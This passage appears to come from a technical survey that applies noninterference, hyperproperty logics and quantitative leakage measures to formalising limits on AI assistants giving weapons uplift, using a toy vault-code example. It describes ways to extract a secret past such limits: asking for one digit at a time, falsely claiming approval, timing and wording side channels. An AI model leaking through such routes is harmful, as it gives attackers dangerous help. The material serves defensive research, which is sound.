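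The standard reply is declassification, which means stating exceptions and requiring noninterference for everything else. Goguen and Meseguer already allowed for this with a conditional version, in which one group must not interfere with another if a stated condition holds. The condition can depend on everything that has happened so far. Sabelfeld and Sands sort later proposals by whether they restrict *what* a system releases, *who* controls the release, *where* in the system it happens or *when*.

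### Four kinds of exception

A rule about *what* the system may release divides the possible secrets into groups and lets the observer learn which group the secret is in, but nothing more. To let the assistant reveal the first digit of the code, we would require only that

if first(c) = first(c′), the actor sees the same things when the code is c as when it is c′

Strict noninterference puts all 100 codes in one group, while this rule makes ten groups of ten. A scientific assistant might tell a laboratory the storage class of a hazardous substance, so that staff know which cabinet to use, but give identical answers about any two substances in the same class. We can treat the library book the same way. If the first digit is already public, we can list it as an exception, and the assistant may then repeat what is in the book but add nothing to it.

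Controlling who decides to release information matters because an attacker may take over the release mechanism. Sabelfeld and Sands describe robust declassification, which requires that an attacker who can influence the system learn no more than one who only watches it. Suppose a university's biosafety officer must approve any detailed laboratory protocol that the assistant gives to students. A student who writes "the officer has already agreed" should get exactly what any other student without approval gets.

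*Where* the release happens can mean a place in the program or a path between levels of secrecy. In the standard example, secret information may reach the public only through a declassifier. A company could apply this to an assistant by sending every answer on a restricted subject through one review program. The rule would then forbid the assistant from putting that material in a file name or an order to a supplier, because neither passes through review.

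Restrictions on *when* information may be released often refer to another event. For example, a software key may be released only after the customer has paid. Similarly, a research assistant might explain a weakness in a supplier's order-screening software only after the supplier has repaired it. Sabelfeld and Sands also include here rules that allow a secret to come out only after an impractically long computation and, more tentatively, rules that allow a leak with a very small probability.

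They leave out *why* a system releases information because they think this depends on the application and belongs to the design stage. This is awkward for weapons uplift, where a vaccine researcher and an attacker may ask the same question for different reasons. The scheme can account for purpose only indirectly, for instance by giving approved researchers control over a release.

### Exceptions that let too much through

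A policy that restricts only one aspect of a release is often easy to get around. Sabelfeld and Sands describe a shop that may reveal at most four digits of a credit card number for each purchase. The policy specifies what the shop may release but not who chooses the digits, so an attacker can ask for different digits with each purchase and collect the whole number. The actor who asks for the code one digit at a time uses the same method.

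Another danger is that one permitted release hides others. Sabelfeld and Sands consider a naive definition under which a program is secure if any two runs either look the same to the observer or include a declassification in at least one of them. Once such a program has released something legitimately, the definition no longer restricts what else it reveals. An equivalent policy for an assistant would let one approved answer exempt the rest of the conversation from scrutiny. The naive definition passes three of their four main tests for a sound policy, including the test that a program with no declassifications must satisfy ordinary noninterference. It fails the fourth, non-occlusion, which requires that a declassification not mask other leaks.

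These tests can show that a set of exceptions has a sound form, but not that the exceptions are wise. Someone still has to decide which parts of chemistry and biology the assistant may release, and consider what an actor could do with all of them together. The aggregation problem recurs here because every piece would now be authorised.

Exceptions that specify what a system may release also don't account for the effort an actor needs to learn a secret. Suppose the assistant may confirm or deny a guess at a code, and there are a hundred possible codes. A wrong guess rules out only one of them, but an actor who can keep asking will eventually find the code. Sabelfeld and Sands observe that a definition based only on what an attacker could learn in principle treats permission to compare a secret with guesses as permission to reveal it. Yet an actor with time for only a few questions is much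 less likely to learn the code by guessing than by being told it.

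## Writing the prohibition in a hyperproperty logic

The requirements so far mix ordinary English with set notation, so readers can disagree about what they cover. Writing them in a formal logic removes some of this ambiguity and allows software to check them against a model of a system.

Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes a single run. Its formulas combine atomic propositions, which are yes-or-no facts about a state, such as "the door is open", with operators for time. X a means that a holds at the next step, F a that it holds now or later, and G a that it holds at every step from now on. The formula a U b means that b eventually holds and that a holds until then. For example, G(asks → F answered) requires every question to be answered eventually. The door rule from the discussion of shields, G(the door opens → the owner asked), is also an LTL formula.

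### Several runs in one formula

LTL can't compare runs because it has no way to refer to more than one. *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2014) introduced HyperLTL, which solves this by naming runs. A HyperLTL formula begins with quantifiers, where ∀π₁ means "for every run π₁" and ∃π₁ means "for some run π₁". An LTL formula follows, with each proposition marked with the number of its run, so open₁ means that the door is open in π₁. All the runs advance together, so the formula always compares step 5 of one run with step 5 of the others.

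An older logic, CTL*, also has quantifiers over runs. But each new quantifier replaces the run that the last one picked, so a formula can refer to only one run at a time and cannot compare two.

Finkbeiner writes observational determinism, the requirement that a system look deterministic to the observer, as

∀π₁. ∀π₂. (l₁ ↔ l₂) → G (o₁ ↔ o₂)

Here l is the observer's input, o is the output the observer sees, and ↔ means that two propositions are both true or both false. The formula means that, for any two runs, if the observer's inputs agree at the first step, the outputs must agree at every step.

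Generalized noninterference, which allows randomness, needs a third run and the secret input h:

∀π₁. ∀π₂. ∃π₃. G ((h₁ ↔ h₃) ∧ (l₂ ↔ l₃) ∧ (o₂ ↔ o₃))

Here π₃ is the run that combines the other two. Because ∃π₃ comes last, π₃ can be different for each pair.

### A rule for the vault

Observational determinism, as written above, doesn't suit a conversation. It compares the observer's inputs only at the first step, so two actors who begin alike and later ask different questions would still have to get the same replies. Finkbeiner's survey contains a better starting point, a formula for independence. He uses it for systems made of several processes, each of which may base its outputs only on the inputs it can see. Applying it to a ban on uplift is a step taken here and not one of his examples. For the vault, it becomes

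∀π₁. ∀π₂. (question₁ ≠ question₂) R (reply₁ = reply₂)

R is the "release" operator. The part on its right must hold up to and including the first step at which the part on its left holds, or forever if the left part never holds. So in any two runs, the replies must agree until the questions differ. The code doesn't appear in the formula, but the two quantifiers cover every pair of runs, including pairs with different codes.

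Because the replies must agree up to and including the step where the questions first differ, each reply in the model must come at least one step after its question. Otherwise the rule would stop the assistant from responding to what the actor has just asked.

Here are two pairs of runs to test it on.

| Pair | Code | Step 1: the actor asks | Step 2: the assistant replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 47 | What is the first digit? | 4 |
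| A | 12 | What is the first digit? | 1 |
| B | 47 | When does the bank open? | At nine |
| B | 12 | Where is the bank? | In Mill Lane |

Pair A breaks the rule at step 2, because the replies differ even though the questions have been the same throughout. In pair B, the questions differ at step 1, when the assistant has said nothing in either run, so the rule does not restrict the replies after that.

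A pair can pass even when both its runs leak. Suppose one actor asks for the first digit when the code is 47, and another asks for the second digit when the code is 12. The rule allows the replies to differ because the questions differ. It catches these leaks only when it compares each run with one where the actor asks the same question but the code is different. The model must therefore include every question under every code, which a collection of real transcripts probably won't do.

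The formula also allows an assistant to open the door to anyone who asks, because the assistant then behaves the same way under every code. We can forbid this by adding the LTL rule about the door, since HyperLTL includes every LTL formula. The formula also wrongly forbids repeating the first digit from the library book, because that reply depends on the code. To allow it, we can change the left-hand side to "the questions or the contents of the book differ". The rule then compares 47 only with the codes from 40 to 49, for which the library book has the same page.

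HyperLTL can also limit how many different outputs a program can produce from the same inputs. Clarkson and colleagues use such a limit to bound how much a deterministic program reveals about a uniformly distributed secret. For the vault, we could forbid eleven runs in which the actor asks the same questions throughout but hears eleven different sequences of replies. An assistant that gives only the first digit passes because it can produce only ten different sequences. One that gives both digits, in one message or two, fails because it can produce a hundred. But an assistant that says random numbers can also produce a hundred, so it fails even though it reveals nothing.

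### Probability

Generalized noninterference concerns only which replies are possible, so it permits the assistant that names the true code with probability 0.99 and otherwise picks one of the hundred codes at random. If the code is 47, the assistant says "47" with probability 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.9901. If the code is anything else, it says "47" with probability 0.0001. Since all the codes were equally likely at first, an actor who hears "47" should believe it with probability

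0.9901 / (0.9901 + 99 × 0.0001) = 0.9901

The actor has gone from 1% to 99% certainty.

Clarkson and colleagues left probabilities to future work. Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour (2018), in *HyperPCTL*, introduced a logic for systems in which each state leads to the next with a fixed probability. Its formulas quantify over states, which we can take to be the starting points of different runs, and can compare the probabilities of what happens from each. A vault rule in this logic would require, for each possible reply r,

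∀σ₁. ∀σ₂. (start₁ ∧ start₂) → P(F r₁) = P(F r₂)

This is the probabilistic version of noninterference, in which each reply has the same probability whatever the code is. The 0.99 assistant fails, but an assistant that picks codes at random passes because every reply has probability 0.01 from every starting state.

The same logic can express looser rules than exact equality, such as differential privacy, which allows the probabilities to differ by up to a chosen factor. Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour illustrate it with a survey about an embarrassing activity. Each person flips a coin and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If it lands heads, they flip again and the second coin decides the answer. A "yes" is then three times as likely from someone who did it as from someone who didn't. Allowing the same factor in the vault would let one reply raise the actor's chance from 1 in 100 to at most 3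 in 102.

HyperPCTL can also subtract one probability from another, which is exactly what the definition of uplift requires. Suppose the model has starting states with the assistant and starting states without it. We can then write

∀σ₁. ∀σ₂. (with₁ ∧ without₂ ∧ otherwise alike) → P(F open₁) − P(F open₂) ≤ 0.05

If the actor dials at random among the codes that still seem possible, this one formula classifies all four kinds of help. Only repeating the book is within the limit, since even telling the actor the first digit adds 0.09 to the chance of dialing the right code.

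This formula adapts one that Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour give for causation, in which a cause makes its effect more likely than it would otherwise be. They warn that the simplest version confuses causes with symptoms. A storm is more likely when a barometer falls, but the falling barometer doesn't cause it. People who consult the assistant about vaults may be better at opening them anyway, so the formula needs the condition "otherwise alike". It also needs a model of what the actor does, with a probability for every step, and no logic can supply those probabilities.

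*Statistical Model Checking for Hyperproperties* (2019) refines this approach with HyperPCTL*, a logic whose formulas name the randomly drawn runs themselves.

### Timing

HyperLTL compares runs step by step, so a difference in speed alone can break a rule. Suppose the assistant looks through its files before refusing to reveal the code, and finds some codes faster than others. It says "I can't tell you that" at step 2 in one run and at step 5 in another. The actor hears the same words, but only one run has a reply at step 2, so the assistant breaks the vault rule. A permitted difference in the length of one reply can likewise misalign everything after it.

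Bozzelli, Peron and Sánchez (2021), in *Asynchronous Extensions of HyperLTL*, offer two remedies. Stuttering HyperLTL skips the steps at which nothing of interest changes and compares only the rest. Context HyperLTL lets a formula move some runs forward while the others stay where they are. Beutner and Finkbeiner (2022), in *HyperATL*, instead add a scheduler, an imaginary player who can pause either run at any step, though not forever. The system passes if the scheduler can pause the runs so that their outputs always line up.

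An asynchronous logic is appropriate only when the actor can't notice the delays it ignores. Clarkson and colleagues give the example of a program that counts down from a secret number without printing anything. Anyone who can time the program learns the number. An assistant that waits 47 seconds before every refusal reveals the code in the same way. The step-by-step rule forbids this if the model records time, but a rule that ignores waiting permits it.

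### Knowledge

The prohibition could instead restrict what the actor comes to know, which may seem more natural than listing what the replies may depend on. Epistemic temporal logic expresses knowledge with an operator K. The formula K(the code is 47) holds at some point in a run if the code is 47 in every run that looks the same to the actor up to that point. The rule would then be that the actor never knows the code. This rule lets the assistant give the first digit, since ten codes remain possible.

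HyperLTL can't express everything that epistemic temporal logic can. Clarkson and colleagues claimed in 2014, in two theorems, that it could. Finkbeiner later reported in a survey, citing 2015 work by Bozzelli, Maubert and Pinchinat, that the two logics are incomparable, meaning each can express something the other can't. Part of the difficulty is that HyperLTL picks all its runs at the start, while knowledge refers at every moment to a new set of runs, those that have looked the same so far. HyperQPTL extends HyperLTL with quantification over atomic propositions, which a formula can use to mark points in time. According to Finkbeiner, it can express everything that epistemic temporal logic can.

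Knowledge in this sense is all or nothing. After the six questions that narrowed the code to 46 or 47, the actor still doesn't know it, although a single guess would be right half the time. An actor who hears "47" from the 0.99 assistant doesn't know the code either, because every other code is still possible. Some epistemic logics also give each agent probabilities, which would deal with both cases. Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour left open how such logics compare with HyperPCTL in expressive power.

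### Ability

The HyperPCTL formula for uplift measures how well one particular actor does. A developer may not know what the actor will try, so may prefer to ask whether the actor has any plan that works. Expressing that question requires quantifying over strategies, which are rules that specify a move for every possible history.

HyperATL*, the logic of Beutner and Finkbeiner, treats a system as a game between several players. The formula

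⟨⟨actor⟩⟩π₁. F open₁

means that the actor has a strategy under which the door eventually opens, whatever the other players do. Formulas can also refer to more than one game, so a rule against uplift could require that if the actor has a winning strategy in the game with the assistant, the actor also has one in the game without it.

Strategies in HyperATL* can use the entire state, including the code. "Dial whatever the code is" therefore counts as a strategy, so according to the formula the actor can open the vault without help, and the assistant never adds anything. *Hyper Strategy Logic* (2024) shows how to exclude such strategies by requiring a player with limited information to make the same move in any two runs that have looked the same to that player. This requirement is itself a hyperproperty. In the vault example, an actor who has heard the same things must dial the same number whether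 the code is 47 or 12. Conversely, *Strategy Logic, Imperfect Information, and Hyperproperties* (2025) shows that a logic with limited information can simulate a comparison between several runs by placing copies of the system side by side.

An insider should be assumed to see the full state. Beutner and Finkbeiner discuss a system that picks a random bit b at each step, takes a bit h from an insider, and outputs 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match. Any output is possible for any sequence of inputs, so the system satisfies generalized noninterference. But an insider who can see b before choosing h controls the output, by entering the opposite of b to send a 1 and b itself to send a 0. An assistant in that position could spell out the code even though every message remained possible under every code. HyperATL* can express the stricter requirement that the insider have no strategy for avoiding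 any particular output.

Help can also make an actor faster without making anything new possible. An actor with unlimited tries can open the vault without help by trying every code, so the assistant saves only time. *On Alternating-Time Temporal Logic, Hyperproperties, and Strategy Sharing* (Beutner and Finkbeiner, 2023) extends an earlier strategy logic so that a formula can express that one group of players reaches a goal sooner, or more often, than another.

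An actor who knows only the first digit and gets one try has no plan that is sure to work, so a rule that forbids only hints that guarantee success would allow this one. A rule against raising the chance of success needs a logic that can express both strategies and probabilities. Finkbeiner lists one such logic, PHL, for systems in which some steps depend on chance and others on somebody's choice.

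### What counts as the same reply

Every formula above relies on atomic propositions that we have to define. For example, "reply₁ = reply₂" is precise only if we specify when two replies count as the same.

One option is to compare the exact words, but few assistants would pass. A language model with the code in its instructions may word a refusal slightly differently whenever the code changes, although nobody intended a signal. It might say "I can't help with that" when the code is 47 and "I'm afraid I can't help" when it is 12, and an exact comparison counts this as a violation.

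The other option is to compare what the replies mean. Both refusals then count as the same, but an actor who discovers that the assistant says "I'm afraid" only when the code is below 50 can still learn about the code from the wording. The comparison must also recognise that "4", "two twos" and "the number of seasons in a year" all reveal the same digit. Two replies can be equivalent for one actor and not for another, because what a text conveys depends on what its reader already knows.

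More expressive logics don't settle whether two texts convey the same thing. Finkbeiner describes HyperTSL, a logic for software with unlimited data, in which formulas can use predicates that the logic doesn't interpret. A rule could therefore include a predicate same(x, y) for "x and y convey the same thing", but someone would still have to decide which texts satisfy it. For laboratory instructions, that person must be able to tell which differences in wording would change what happens in the lab.

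## The case for limiting how much information leaks

A useful assistant almost always reveals something, and even a refusal can depend slightly on what the assistant knows. We could limit the total amount it reveals, instead of listing exceptions to noninterference or deciding which pairs of texts convey the same thing. The assistant could then reveal a little about the secret, where "a little" is a number that someone can state in advance and measure.

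Smith's *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (2009) gives the example of an election, where individual votes should stay secret but the tally must be published. Suppose six people choose between two candidates by tossing coins. An outsider has a 1 in 64 chance of guessing all six votes before seeing the tally and, on average, a 7 in 64 chance after seeing it. Noninterference forbids publishing the tally, while a limit on leakage can allow it and still forbid publishing the ballots.

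The HyperLTL rule that allowed at most ten different sequences of replies was a crude limit of this kind, but it counted random numbers as leaks. A better measure has to account for how likely each reply is.

### Systems as channels

A channel is a table of probabilities with a row for each possible secret and a column for each thing the observer might see. The entry C(x, y) is the probability that the observer sees y when the secret is x, so each row adds up to 1.

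Consider two assistants that know the code of the vault. Whatever the actor asks, assistant A tells the whole code one time in ten, at random, and otherwise says nothing. Assistant B always tells the actor whether the code is even. Two of the hundred rows look like this:

| | A says "46" | A says "47" | A says nothing | B says "even" | B says "odd" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code 46 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
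| Code 47 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |

We calculate what the actor believes after a reply by multiplying each entry in that reply's column by the prior probability of its row, then dividing each product by the sum of the products. The column for "47" has only one entry above zero, so an actor who hears "47" is certain which row is the true one. The column for silence has 0.9 in every row, so silence from A doesn't change the actor's beliefs. If all the rows of a channel are identical, no reply changes any belief, and the system satisfies the probabilistic version of noninterference.

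Channels also give one way to decide when two replies count as the same. *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2014) merges two columns if one is a multiple of the other, because both then lead to the same beliefs about the secret. "Four" and "two twos" merge if the assistant uses them in the same proportion under every code. "I can't help" and "I'm afraid I can't help" don't merge if the second is more common for codes below 50. This test requires knowing the probability of each reply under each code, but not judging what the words mean.

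Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) found in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* that language models that refuse to state a secret can still leave information about it in their replies to harmless, unrelated requests. An analysis that treats the model as a channel includes this information, which a rule against stating the secret does not cover.

### Shannon leakage

The oldest way to attach a number to a channel comes from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. The entropy of a secret X is

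H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x))

where the sum runs over all possible values x. It measures uncertainty in bits. The vault has 100 equally likely codes, so its entropy is log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits. After a reply, the actor has new probabilities and therefore a new entropy. The average of this over all replies, weighted by how often each occurs, is the remaining uncertainty H(X|Y). Shannon leakage, also known as mutual information, is the difference:

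I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Assistant A removes all 6.64 bits of uncertainty one time in ten and none otherwise, so it leaks 0.66 bits on average. Assistant B always halves the number of possible codes, so it leaks exactly 1 bit. Measured by Shannon leakage, B is worse.

An actor with one try at the dial would disagree. With A's help the actor succeeds whenever A tells the code, and otherwise still has the original 1 in 100 chance:

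0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109

B's help leaves 50 codes, so the chance rises from 0.01 to 0.02. A limit of 0.8 bits would forbid B, which doubles the chance, but allow the other assistant, which raises it nearly elevenfold.

When Smith wrote, Shannon's measure was becoming the consensus choice for information-flow research. Reassuringly, zero leakage under this measure corresponds to noninterference. But a developer who accepts some leakage also needs values above zero to be meaningful. Fano's inequality converts remaining uncertainty into a lower bound on the chance that a single guess fails, but the bound is often very weak. For assistant B, it guarantees a failure rate of at least 70%, while the true rate is 98%.

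Smith uses two programs to show how far the measure can go wrong. The secret is a random 64-bit number (his version covers other lengths too). The first program prints the whole number if it is divisible by 8, and otherwise prints 1. The second always prints the number's last nine bits.

| | Shannon leakage | Chance of guessing the number in one try |
|---|---|---|
| Prints the number if it is divisible by 8 | 8.17 bits | About 1 in 8 |
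| Prints the last nine bits | 9 bits | 1 in 2⁵⁵ |

The second program leaves an attacker with about 36 quadrillion equally likely numbers to guess from. The first reveals the whole secret one time in eight, yet it is slightly safer as measured by Shannon leakage. This is because entropy is an average over all possible outcomes, so a small chance of total disclosure barely changes it.

### Min-entropy leakage

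Smith's remedy is to start from the threat and define the measure to fit it. The vulnerability V(X) of a secret is the probability of its most likely value, which is the actor's chance of guessing it in one try. After an observation, the vulnerability is the average chance of a correct guess:

V(X|Y) = Σ_y max_x p(x) C(x, y)

In words, we multiply each row of the channel by the prior probability of its secret, take the largest entry in each column, and add these up. Min-entropy leakage is the logarithm of the factor by which the chance has grown:

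L = log₂( V(X|Y) / V(X) )

The logarithm only converts the factor into bits, so assistant A's factor of 10.9 is a leakage of 3.45 bits and B's factor of 2 is a leakage of 1 bit. The ranking of Smith's two programs also reverses, with about 61 bits for the one that sometimes prints everything and 9 bits for the other.

If the system never behaves randomly and all secrets are equally likely, min-entropy leakage is the logarithm of the number of different outputs. This justifies counting sequences of replies in HyperLTL. With 100 possible secrets, ten possible sequences mean at most a 10 in 100 chance of guessing the secret in one try, and a leakage of at most 3.3 bits.

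Smith justifies limiting the actor to one try by noting that the chance of success within m tries is at most m times the vulnerability, which is the chance of success in one try. If a realistic number of tries gives a worrying chance of success, a single try must therefore already give a fairly worrying one. The argument holds, but the bound can be loose. After a reply from A, three tries succeed with probability 0.127, well below three times the single-try probability of 0.109.

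Smith also found that his own measure barely distinguishes two programs that pose different risks. A third program always prints everything except the last three bits of the number, which leaves the attacker eight candidates and a 1 in 8 chance of guessing correctly in one try. The chance is almost the same with the first program, which prints the number only when it is divisible by 8, so the two programs have almost identical min-entropy leakage. But an attacker with eight tries always defeats the third program. If a wrong guess sets off an alarm, the first program may be worse, because the attacker can tell when it has printed the number and can wait until then to guess. Smith concedes that a single value is unlikely to capture such different situations.

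### Gain functions

In *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2012), the situation becomes part of the measure. A gain function g(w, x) states how much the actor gains by choosing w when the secret is x, where w comes from a list W of available guesses or actions. In the original version gains run from 0 to 1. Before any observation, the best the actor can expect is

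V_g(π) = max_w Σ_x π(x) g(w, x)

where π is the prior. After the observation, the actor chooses the best w for each reply separately, and V_g(π, C) is the average of the results over all replies. The g-leakage is log₂( V_g(π, C) / V_g(π) ). If W is the list of codes and the gain is 1 for the right code and 0 for any other, this is min-entropy leakage again.

To allow three tries, we let W be all sets of three codes and set the gain to 1 if the true code is in the set. The actor's chance without help is then 0.03. Assistant A raises it to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.03 = 0.127, and B raises it to 3/50 = 0.06. The g-leakage is 2.08 bits for A and 1 bit for B, so A is still worse, but by less than before.

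Other gain functions change the comparison further.

| What the actor gains from | Without help | With A | With B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the code in one try | 0.01 | 0.109 | 0.02 |
| Finding it within three tries | 0.03 | 0.127 | 0.06 |
| Finding it within ten tries | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| One optional try, where a wrong code costs as much as the right one is worth | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Naming the first digit | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
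| Naming whether the code is even | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1 |

With ten tries, B becomes the more dangerous assistant. An actor who fears the alarm has no use for B's reply, because a 2% chance of success isn't worth the risk, but can wait for A to reveal the code. B's reply is also useless to someone who wants the first digit, but it fully answers someone who only needs to know whether the code is even.

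For an actor who can keep trying all night, the relevant measure is the average number of tries needed to find the code. Without a reply, this is 50.5, whatever order the actor tries the codes in. A reply from A reduces it to 45.6, and one from B reduces it to 25.5. Shannon leakage therefore ranks the assistants correctly for this actor, although it ranked them wrongly for an actor with one try.

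Alvim and colleagues show that Shannon leakage is itself a special case, if we measure leakage as a difference instead of a ratio and allow the actor infinitely many choices. The actor announces a probability for every possible secret and is scored by the logarithm of the probability given to the true one. *Quantitative Information Flow Under Generic Leakage Functions and Adaptive Adversaries* describes a long-standing debate over Shannon entropy and min-entropy. On this reading, that debate is partly a disagreement about what the attacker is trying to do.

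### Information that matters for a capability

Developers who want to prevent weapons uplift care about information that helps somebody do something. Gain functions are a natural way to express this because they value information by how much it improves the actor's best available action. *The Science of Quantitative Information Flow* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2020) uses the gain function to represent the actions open to the adversary and what each is worth for each value of the secret, and the prior to represent what the adversary already knows.

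Suppose the assistant also knows the names of the vault's last fifty owners. Reciting them could convey hundreds of bits, far more than the 6.64 bits in the code. But if the names give no information about the code and the gain function rewards only opening the vault, reciting them leaks nothing. A limit in bits would wrongly block the names and might still allow the two-digit code.

The prior and the list of actions W also describe the three kinds of customer from the first section. An expert's prior already favours the right answer, so a correct reply changes little. A person with no technical schooling has a short W, and perhaps none of the actions on it would succeed even with perfect information. The novice has an uninformed prior and a longer list, and gains the most. If the actor has already read in the library book that the first digit is 4, the prior covers only the codes from 40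 to 49, and an assistant that repeats the digit leaks nothing.

Information can also change beliefs without changing what anyone should do. Alvim and colleagues give the example of an imperfect cancer test. One patient in 125 has the disease, and the test is positive for 90% of those who have it and 7% of those who don't. Even after a positive result, the patient probably doesn't have cancer, so someone who only wants to guess the diagnosis should say "no cancer" either way. Min-entropy leakage is therefore zero. But if finding a cancer is worth 124 times as much as correctly clearing a healthy patient, the result changes the best decision and multiplies the expected gain by 1.83. A developer who measured only whether an actor's most likely answer was correct could miss this kind of help, because an attacker may find an unlikely possibility worth trying.

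A limit on leakage still needs the separate rule about the door, since opening the vault reveals nothing about the code.

### Ratios and differences

Min-entropy leakage and the original g-leakage depend on the ratio of the actor's prospects after the reply to those before it. Alvim and colleagues (2014) argue that the difference between the two is sometimes more important. Their example is a database with a thousand users, each with a random 10-bit password. A program reveals the password of one user, chosen at random.

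An attacker who wants the entire database starts with a 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ chance of success and ends with a 2⁻⁹⁹⁹⁰ chance. An attacker who wants any one password starts with a 2⁻¹⁰ chance and ends with certainty. Both chances grow by a factor of 1,024, so the leakage is 10 bits in each case. The absolute increase in the chance of success is negligible for the first attacker and about 0.999 for the second.

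Additive leakage is V_g(π, C) − V_g(π). If the gain is 1 when the actor's action succeeds and 0 when it fails, the first term is the chance of success with the assistant and the second is the chance without it. Additive leakage then equals the uplift p₁ − p₀ for an actor who makes the best use of each reply and gets only information from the assistant. None of the other measures is as directly connected to what developers say they want to prevent.

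Alvim and colleagues don't think the difference is always enough. They consider a rise from 0.000001 to 0.300001 far more significant than one from 0.4 to 0.7, and suggest that, roughly, leakage is significant only when both the ratio and the difference are large. This seems less convincing for weapons, because if success would kill a given number of people, both rises add the same expected number of deaths. The ratio may still be useful evidence that the assistant made the attack possible at all, which is closer to what OpenAI means by "net new" harm.

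### When nobody knows the prior or the gain function

All these calculations need someone to write a prior and a gain function, which is easy for the vault. For a weapon, the gain function would have to list what an actor might try and how well each attempt would work under each possible state of the relevant science. Few people could write such a table, and a good one would itself be dangerous to publish. The prior is no easier to write, because different actors know different things and the ones who matter most won't reveal what they know.

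Mistakes in estimating an attacker's initial chance of guessing a secret, or the gain from learning it, can be serious. Alvim and colleagues note that people choose some passwords far more often than others, so a calculation that treats every password as equally likely understates the attacker's initial chance. Gains also change over time. Knowing somebody's favourite dish may be harmless today, but medical researchers keep finding links between diet and disease, and a future insurer might pay for the information.

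Capacity results partly address this problem. A capacity is the largest leakage a channel can cause over all priors, all gain functions, or both. The 2020 book presents it as the worst leakage a defender might face. For min-entropy leakage, the maximum over all priors is the logarithm of the sum of each column's largest entry in the channel. Assistant B has two columns, each with a largest entry of 1, so the sum is 2. Assistant A has a hundred columns with a largest entry of 0.1 and one with 0.9, so the sum is 10.9.

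The Miracle Theorem extends this to every gain function without negative values. Whatever the actor knows beforehand and whatever the actor wants, a reply from B can at most double the expected gain, and a reply from A can at most multiply it by 10.9. B reaches its limit in the last row of the earlier table, where it raises the actor's gain from 0.5 to 1. Alvim and colleagues prove that for any prior that gives every secret a nonzero probability, some gain function reaches the limit.

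Capacity also bounds leakage through connections that nobody has noticed yet. Suppose the assistant never discusses the code but will tell anyone the owner's date of birth, and the owner used the day of the month as the code. An actor who knows this can learn the code by asking for the date of birth. Alvim and colleagues prove that the leakage about one secret through a channel that carries another can't exceed the capacity of that channel, however the two secrets are correlated. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage via Generalized Gain Functions* (2022) develops a related measure that takes the worst case over everything the actor might want to infer from the secret, including quantities that the secret only partly determines.

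These guarantees are strong, especially for a developer who can't predict how someone will use an answer. But they have two weaknesses as a rule against uplift.

First, a bound on the ratio gives little protection if the actor's initial chance is already substantial. Doubling a chance of one in a million is tolerable in a way that doubling a chance of 0.4 is not. Capacity can also be measured additively, which can reverse the ranking. Suppose all codes are equally likely. Across all gain functions in which, for any given choice, the best and worst outcomes differ by at most 1, a reply from A can add at most 0.099 to the actor's expected gain, while a reply from B can add up to 0.5. B therefore has the larger additive capacity even though A has the larger multiplicative one, so the developer still has to decide which worst case is relevant.

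Second, a limit that holds for every gain function gives up the advantage of gain functions. It treats the names of the former owners as potentially worth as much as the code, because to some imaginable actor they are. An assistant that can teach ordinary chemistry would have an enormous capacity, because a student might want to know many things. A capacity limit strict enough to rule out serious help with weapons would also rule out most other help.

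An intermediate approach is to fix what we know and take the worst case over the rest. A developer may have a reasonable idea of what the actor wants to achieve but not of what the actor knows, or the reverse. With a known prior, Alvim and colleagues can find the largest additive leakage over all gain functions in time proportional to the size of the channel's table. But with an unknown prior and a single try at the secret, deciding whether the additive capacity reaches a given threshold is NP-complete, so no efficient method is known and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. For a language model, the table would have a column for every possible text, so even the known-prior calculation is impractical without some way to simplify it. Estimating leakage from samples and checking leakage limits as hyperproperties are separate problems.

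### Limits on each reply

A developer who has chosen a measure must also decide whether the limit applies to each reply or to everything the actor sees. A limit on each reply is easier to enforce, but Smith noticed that it can hide large differences in how much a series of replies leaks. "Is the code 47?" and "Is the code below 50?" both have two possible answers, and an honest answer to either raises the chance of success in one try from 0.01 to 0.02, so each leaks 1 bit of min-entropy. After six questions of the first kind the chance is 0.07, and after six well-chosen questions of the second kind it is 0.64.

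Shannon leakage is better behaved here. If the replies are independent of one another once the secret is fixed, then N replies that each leak I bits can't leak more than N × I bits in total. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, use this to calculate how many observations an actor needs. To identify the secret with a chance of error no greater than ε, the actor needs at least

N ≥ log₂(1/ε) / I

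observations. Halving the leakage of each reply doubles this minimum, so the bound lets a developer trade the amount revealed per reply against the number of replies allowed.

For assistant A, I = 0.664 bits. An actor who wants to be right nine times in ten has ε = 0.1, and log₂ 10 is 3.32, so the bound requires at least 5 replies. If A decides independently in each reply whether to reveal the code, the actor actually needs 22.

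The derivation of the short formula requires enough possible secrets for the chosen accuracy. With K equally likely secrets, (1 − ε) log₂ K − 1 must be at least log₂(1/ε). The vault meets this condition at ε = 0.1 but fails it at ε = 0.01. Kaneko and Baldwin also state the bound without the condition, but it can't hold for every ε. An assistant that tells the code leaks 6.64 bits in one reply and leaves no error, whereas the formula would give a minimum number of replies that keeps growing as ε shrinks.

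Even where it holds, the bound gives only the minimum number of replies an actor needs, and the actual number may be higher. B leaks more per reply than A, so its minimum is lower, but an actor who asks B again gets the same answer, and the chance of success never rises above 0.02. The bound also concerns actors who want to be nearly certain. With A's help, an actor has a chance of more than one in ten after the first reply, long before reaching the minimum for 90% accuracy. A limit that only delays near-certainty is therefore inadequate if a single success would be catastrophic.

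## A leakage limit for hazardous knowledge in language models

Researchers developed the leakage measures above for secrets such as passwords, ballots and salaries. David Glukhov and colleagues at the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute and the University of Oxford have applied the same approach to dangerous knowledge in language models. They propose a measure of leakage, a limit on it and a mechanism for enforcing the limit. Their work grew out of an earlier paper on why filters fail.

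### Why filters on single outputs fall short

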